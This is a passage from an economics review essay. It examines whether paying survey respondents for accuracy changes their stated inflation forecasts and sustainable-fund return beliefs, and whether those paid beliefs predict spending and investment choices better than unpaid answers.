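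If the unpaid answers were partly careless in this way, payment helped by bringing people's reports closer to what they believed. But payment may also have made people think harder about the game and choose their actions more carefully. Their beliefs and actions would then match better even if an unpaid question had measured their original beliefs accurately.

### Paying for inflation forecasts

Drobot and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans online in September 2024. Everyone gave a point forecast of inflation over the next year (their prior), read the Federal Reserve's latest forecasts, and then gave a density forecast (their posterior). All participants received $2 immediately. A quarter were also due a fixed $4 a year later, while the rest could earn up to $10 for accuracy. The researchers set the rewards so that every group could expect to earn about the same, which means higher pay for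 some people can't explain the results.

The last column of the table shows how much higher a person's posterior was, on average, for each extra percentage point in her prior. A lower number means that people's posteriors depended less on the priors they had stated.

| Forecast that could earn money | Average prior | Standard deviation of priors | Extra posterior per point of prior |
|---|---|---|---|
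| Neither | 5.5% | 24.9 points | 0.079 points |
| Posterior only | 6.8% | 22.6 points | 0.039 points |
| Prior only | 2.8% | 14.3 points | 0.116 points |
| One of the two, chosen at random | 2.7% | 19.3 points | 0.060 points |

People who could earn money from their priors expected inflation of 2.7% on average, while everyone else expected 6.1%. Professional forecasters expected 2.1%. Drobot and colleagues wrote before the actual figure was known, so they could judge accuracy only against other forecasts.

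The medians were much closer, at 2.0% with payment and 2.7% without, and a test showed no clear difference. Much of the fall in the average therefore came from a drop in very high answers. But payment changed more ordinary answers too. The shares of people in the two groups who forecast inflation below a given level differed by up to 14 percentage points, and this largest gap was at a level within the middle half of all answers.

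Paid respondents also seem to have taken more care. The share who gave a whole number fell from 91% to 77%, and the share who gave a multiple of five from 42% to 25%. The group with no accuracy payment spent about nine and a half minutes on the survey. People paid only for their prior spent about a minute longer, and those who could earn money for either forecast spent nearly two minutes longer.

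Some of the fall in the average may instead come from the payment formula. A perfect prior earned $10, and each percentage point of error halved the reward, so a forecast three points off earned only $1.25. Drobot and colleagues say this rule rewards reporting the median. That is true if the belief is symmetric with one peak, and roughly true if it covers a very narrow range, but otherwise the report with the highest expected payment can be far from the median.

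A woman might think inflation has a 45% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 5% and a 35% chance of being 10%. Her median is 5% and her mean is 5.4%. Reporting 5% would earn her $2.67 on average, while reporting 2% would earn her $4.76. Without payment, she might well have said 5%. Payment could therefore lower her forecast by three percentage points without changing her belief or making her more careful. Many households worry about a burst of high inflation, so lopsided beliefs like hers may be common.

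### Did payment triple learning?

Researchers who give people information often calculate a learning rate, which is how far people move from their prior belief toward the new information, as a share of the gap between the two. If someone expects 10% inflation, reads an official forecast of 2% and then says 6%, her learning rate is 50%. Drobot and colleagues report that paying for accuracy in the posterior, the belief stated after seeing the information, more than tripled the effect of the Federal Reserve's forecast on this rate.

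Paying for the posterior tripled the learning rate only after an adjustment for the change of question format. The raw rates were 93.8% when neither forecast earned money and 100% when the posterior did. In March 2025, Drobot and colleagues gave an unpaid group both questions with no information in between, and this group still had an apparent learning rate of 91%.

People could seem to learn without being told anything because of the density question. Its highest range was 12% or more, and the researchers counted answers in that range as 12%. Someone who first forecast 50% and then put all her probability in the top range would appear to have lowered her forecast by 38 points. If the official forecast was 2.7%, her learning rate would be 80%.

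Subtracting the 91% leaves 2.8 points of learning without payment and 9 points with it, which gives the tripling. But the 2.8 points are the difference between two large, uncertain numbers. Their standard errors imply that the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5 points, so the multiple could be much larger or smaller than three. The adjustment also assumes that people surveyed in March 2025 reacted to the change of format the same way people had six months earlier.

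The payment for the posterior also rewarded exaggeration, because it used the linear formula: $10 times the probability a person had placed on the range that turned out to be correct. If someone gives a 50% chance to inflation of 2% to 4%, a 30% chance to 0% to 2%, and a 20% chance to 4% to 8%, reporting those beliefs honestly earns her $3.80 on average, while putting everything on 2% to 4% earns her $5 on average. That range also contained the Federal Reserve's forecast, so a person who was exaggerating for money would look like someone who had learned a great deal.

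People paid only for their prior stayed closest to it afterwards. Drobot and colleagues suggest that these participants had little reason to reconsider once they had finished the part that could earn them money. But these participants had also given fewer extreme priors, so the change of format pulled fewer of their answers towards the middle. Either way, paying for one answer can affect how close a later unpaid answer stays to it.

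### Forecasts and planned spending

The March 2025 survey also tested whether paid forecasts were more closely related to behaviour than unpaid ones. Half of the 514 new participants received a flat fee, and the other half could earn money for either their point forecast or their density forecast. Everyone then gave the percentage change they expected in their household's total spending over the next 12 months.

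Each extra percentage point of expected inflation was associated with 0.113 points more planned spending when forecasts were unpaid (standard error 0.079) and 0.218 points more when they were paid (standard error 0.115). Drobot and colleagues conclude that paid forecasts predict spending better because only the paid slope was statistically significant, though only at the 10% level. Their conclusion requires evidence that the two slopes differ from each other, which testing each slope separately does not provide.

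The difference is 0.105. Because the groups contain different people, its standard error is

√(0.079² + 0.115²) ≈ 0.14.

The difference of 0.105 is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.38, so the data are compatible with payment weakening the link between beliefs and choices or strengthening it a great deal. The survey would have needed about 7,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.105.

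A steeper slope also does not necessarily mean better prediction. Suppose payment led everyone to report a forecast halfway between their unpaid answer and 2%. Differences between people's forecasts would halve, so the slope would double, but the forecasts would predict spending just as well. Payment made forecasts less spread out in the September survey. If paid and unpaid forecasts were as spread out in March as they were in September, a forecast one standard deviation higher would go with 2.7 points more planned spending in the unpaid group and 3.7 points more in the paid group. The difference would still favour the paid forecasts, but it would be much smaller than the slopes suggest.

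The spending question measured planned spending, not actual purchases. Someone who expects prices to rise by 8% may say her spending will rise by 8% because she intends to buy the same things, in which case her answer mostly repeats her inflation forecast. People who tend to write large numbers will also give large answers to both questions. Drobot (2025), in *Incentives in Macroeconomics*, registered inflation forecasts and changes in them as the main outcomes, so the spending result is best treated as exploratory.

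People's point forecasts were closer to the means of their density forecasts when they were paid, with an average gap of 3.6 percentage points compared with 9.8 without payment. Part of this improvement comes from the drop in extreme answers. The highest range in the density forecast counts as roughly 12%, so someone whose point forecast is 50% cannot give a density forecast that matches it. The benefit also seemed to carry over to forecasts of inflation three years ahead, which nobody was paid for. These averaged 7.0% in the unpaid group and 4.2% among people paid for their one-year forecasts, although the difference was only borderline significant.

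Payment may also have encouraged people to look things up. In the March survey, 15% of the paid group said they had consulted a source, compared with 8% of the unpaid group. That difference is too small to explain the September results on its own. If payment had the same effect on searching in September, each extra searcher would have had to lower their forecast by almost 50 percentage points to bring the average down from 6.1% to 2.7%. However, some people may have searched without admitting it.

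Drobot and colleagues deliberately chose simple payments, although they acknowledge that an honest answer was not always the most profitable. In a separate 2025 experiment, Drobot and four co-authors found that simple payments produced more consistent inflation forecasts than more complicated schemes that in theory make honesty the best choice. This agrees with what Banko-Ferran and colleagues found for known probabilities, where complicated rules took more mental effort than an unpaid question. Gneezy and two co-authors concluded from a literature review that unpaid questions seem to do as well as rather complex payment methods, and suspected that simple payments would do better than complex ones. But consistency is an easier test than prediction, because someone who answers 2% to every question about inflation is perfectly consistent even if her financial choices don't reflect that forecast.

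### Beliefs about sustainable funds

*Sustainability Preferences*, by Bauer, Dong and Jiao, reports a survey in which investors made an actual choice. The researchers recruited clients of Meesman, a Dutch firm that sells index funds, in the summer of 2023, and 287 people completed the survey. At the end, participants divided €400 between a fund with a strong focus on sustainability and a broader world stock fund. If they won the money in a lottery, Meesman would invest it as they had instructed.

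Before that, the researchers had asked about returns in several ways. One was an ordinary unpaid question about whether sustainable funds would return much less, a bit less, the same, a bit more or much more than less sustainable ones. About 51% expected lower returns and 29% expected higher ones.

In one paid method, participants didn't have to state any numbers. They saw six years of returns from an unnamed fund and chose between bets that paid €50 depending on its return the following year. They first chose whether to bet on a return of at least zero or on a loss. Someone who chose the former then bet on whether the return would be above or below 20%, and so on. After five choices, the researchers knew, to within 1.25 percentage points, the return she thought the fund was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. As with the matching-probability method, a dislike of risk doesn't affect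 her choices.

Half the participants also learned that the fund had the highest sustainability rating. They expected a return of 7.7% on average, compared with 4.4% among those who didn't know the rating. So the bets suggested that investors saw the rating as a good sign for returns, although most of them had seemed to think sustainable funds did worse when they answered the unpaid question. Even people who had given that pessimistic answer expected a higher return from the fund if they knew its rating.

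The researchers also used choice matching, which adds a reward to a multiple-choice question. They randomly assigned people to three groups and asked them whether index funds that exclude companies with poor sustainability scores would do better or worse than funds that don't. The first group earned nothing for its answers. The second could earn up to €50 for predicting what share of the other participants had answered "the same" or higher. The third could earn this reward plus the average prediction reward of everyone who had given the same answer as they had.

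This extra reward is meant to encourage honesty. If a participant assumes that people who give the answer she truly believes also think as she does, she should want to be matched with them. But the reward didn't depend on how the funds performed, so the method pays for honesty under that assumption, not for accuracy. Someone who thinks that optimists are better at predicting the crowd has an incentive to pretend to be an optimist. The stakes were also small. Only one participant would receive money for the belief questions, so a €50 reward was worth less than 20 cents on average.

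The table shows how each kind of belief relates to the amount people put in the sustainable fund, after adjusting for their background and preferences. One step is the gap between neighbouring answers, such as "the same" and "a bit higher".

| Belief question | Participants | Extra money in the sustainable fund | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question, unpaid | 282 | €13.60 per step | €9.30 |
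| Choice matching, unpaid | 99 | €21.08 per step | €17.25 |
| Choice matching, paid for predicting others | 88 | €12.04 per step | €17.56 |
| Choice matching, paid for both | 87 | €31.23 per step | €15.07 |
| Bets on a highly rated fund | 129 | €1.62 per percentage point | €0.89 |

Bauer and colleagues report that unpaid answers did not predict how people invested, while beliefs from the bets and from choice matching with both rewards did. By the usual 5% standard, only the choice-matching result is significant, since the result for the bets has a *p*-value of 0.07. The ordinary unpaid answers also pointed in the expected direction, and their lack of significance does not show that they had no link to investment.

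The bets and the ordinary question use different scales, so we compare them in standard deviations. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the bets put about €23 more in the sustainable fund, compared with about €13 more for the ordinary question. The standard errors are roughly €13 and €9, so the apparent advantage of the bets could easily be due to chance.

Even if the bets had clearly predicted choices better than the ordinary question, that would not have shown that payment was the reason. The bets were about one fund in one year, while the ordinary question was about sustainable funds in general. The bets also took longer and came with a record of past returns, and the researchers could calculate people's beliefs from them instead of asking directly. Bauer and colleagues accept that payment was not the only difference between the methods.

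The three choice-matching groups come closest to isolating the effect of payment, because everyone answered the same question and chance determined who could earn money. The slope was €10 higher with both rewards than with none, with a standard error of about €23 on that difference. The group paid only for predicting others had a lower slope than the unpaid group. These results give no clear evidence that payment improves prediction, but the groups are too small to rule out a large benefit.

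Payment seemed to change some answers. Participants in all three groups could revise their answer before confirming it. In the group with both rewards, 12% switched from expecting lower returns to expecting higher ones, and 4% switched the other way. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people had first understated the returns to avoid looking as if they bought sustainable funds for the money. If so, that would be a good reason to pay investors for their answers. However, the group had 93 people, so the difference was only about seven people, and it was borderline significant.

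The investment decision was also an imprecise test of these beliefs, so even a perfectly measured belief about returns might have predicted it only weakly. The broader fund tracked indexes with their own sustainability criteria, so someone who expected such funds to do well had a reason to like both. Many people also cared about more than returns. Participants put about €22 more into the sustainable fund for each step up a seven-point scale of how much good they thought sustainable investing did.

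### A test that would isolate payment

A cleaner experiment would ask everyone the same question, choose at random who is paid for accuracy, and later give everyone the same decision with real consequences. Armantier and colleagues' inflation investment task would suit this well. A new version could pay a random half of respondents for the accuracy of their inflation forecasts and the other half a flat fee worth about the same on average.

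The investment task should come as a surprise, ideally some days after the forecast, so that people can't repeat a number they recently typed. The researchers would pay each person in the accuracy group for either the forecast or the investment, but not both, to prevent hedging. They would also have to use a payment formula that rewards the same summary of a belief that the unpaid question asks for. Otherwise, they might compare one group's medians with another group's most likely values.

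Some people should invest without first giving a forecast. If the paid group invests differently from them, payment may have changed what people believe or how they choose, perhaps by leading them to look up a forecast. A close match between paid forecasts and investments would then be weak evidence of what people believed when they arrived. Another flat-fee group could receive a strong request to be accurate and a minimum time to think, to test whether payment does anything that a request cannot.

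Researchers could test how payment works by asking for each forecast twice and using the two answers to correct for random error. If payment only reduces this error, the slope relating choices to forecasts should be the same for paid and unpaid forecasts after the correction. Researchers could then either pay people or ask them again, whichever costs less.

An experiment testing whether paid forecasts predict choices better than unpaid ones would have to be large. If unpaid forecasts correlated with choices at 0.30 and paid forecasts at 0.40, a useful improvement, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bauer and colleagues had about 90 in each of their choice-matching groups, and Drobot and colleagues had 257 in each group when they asked about spending.
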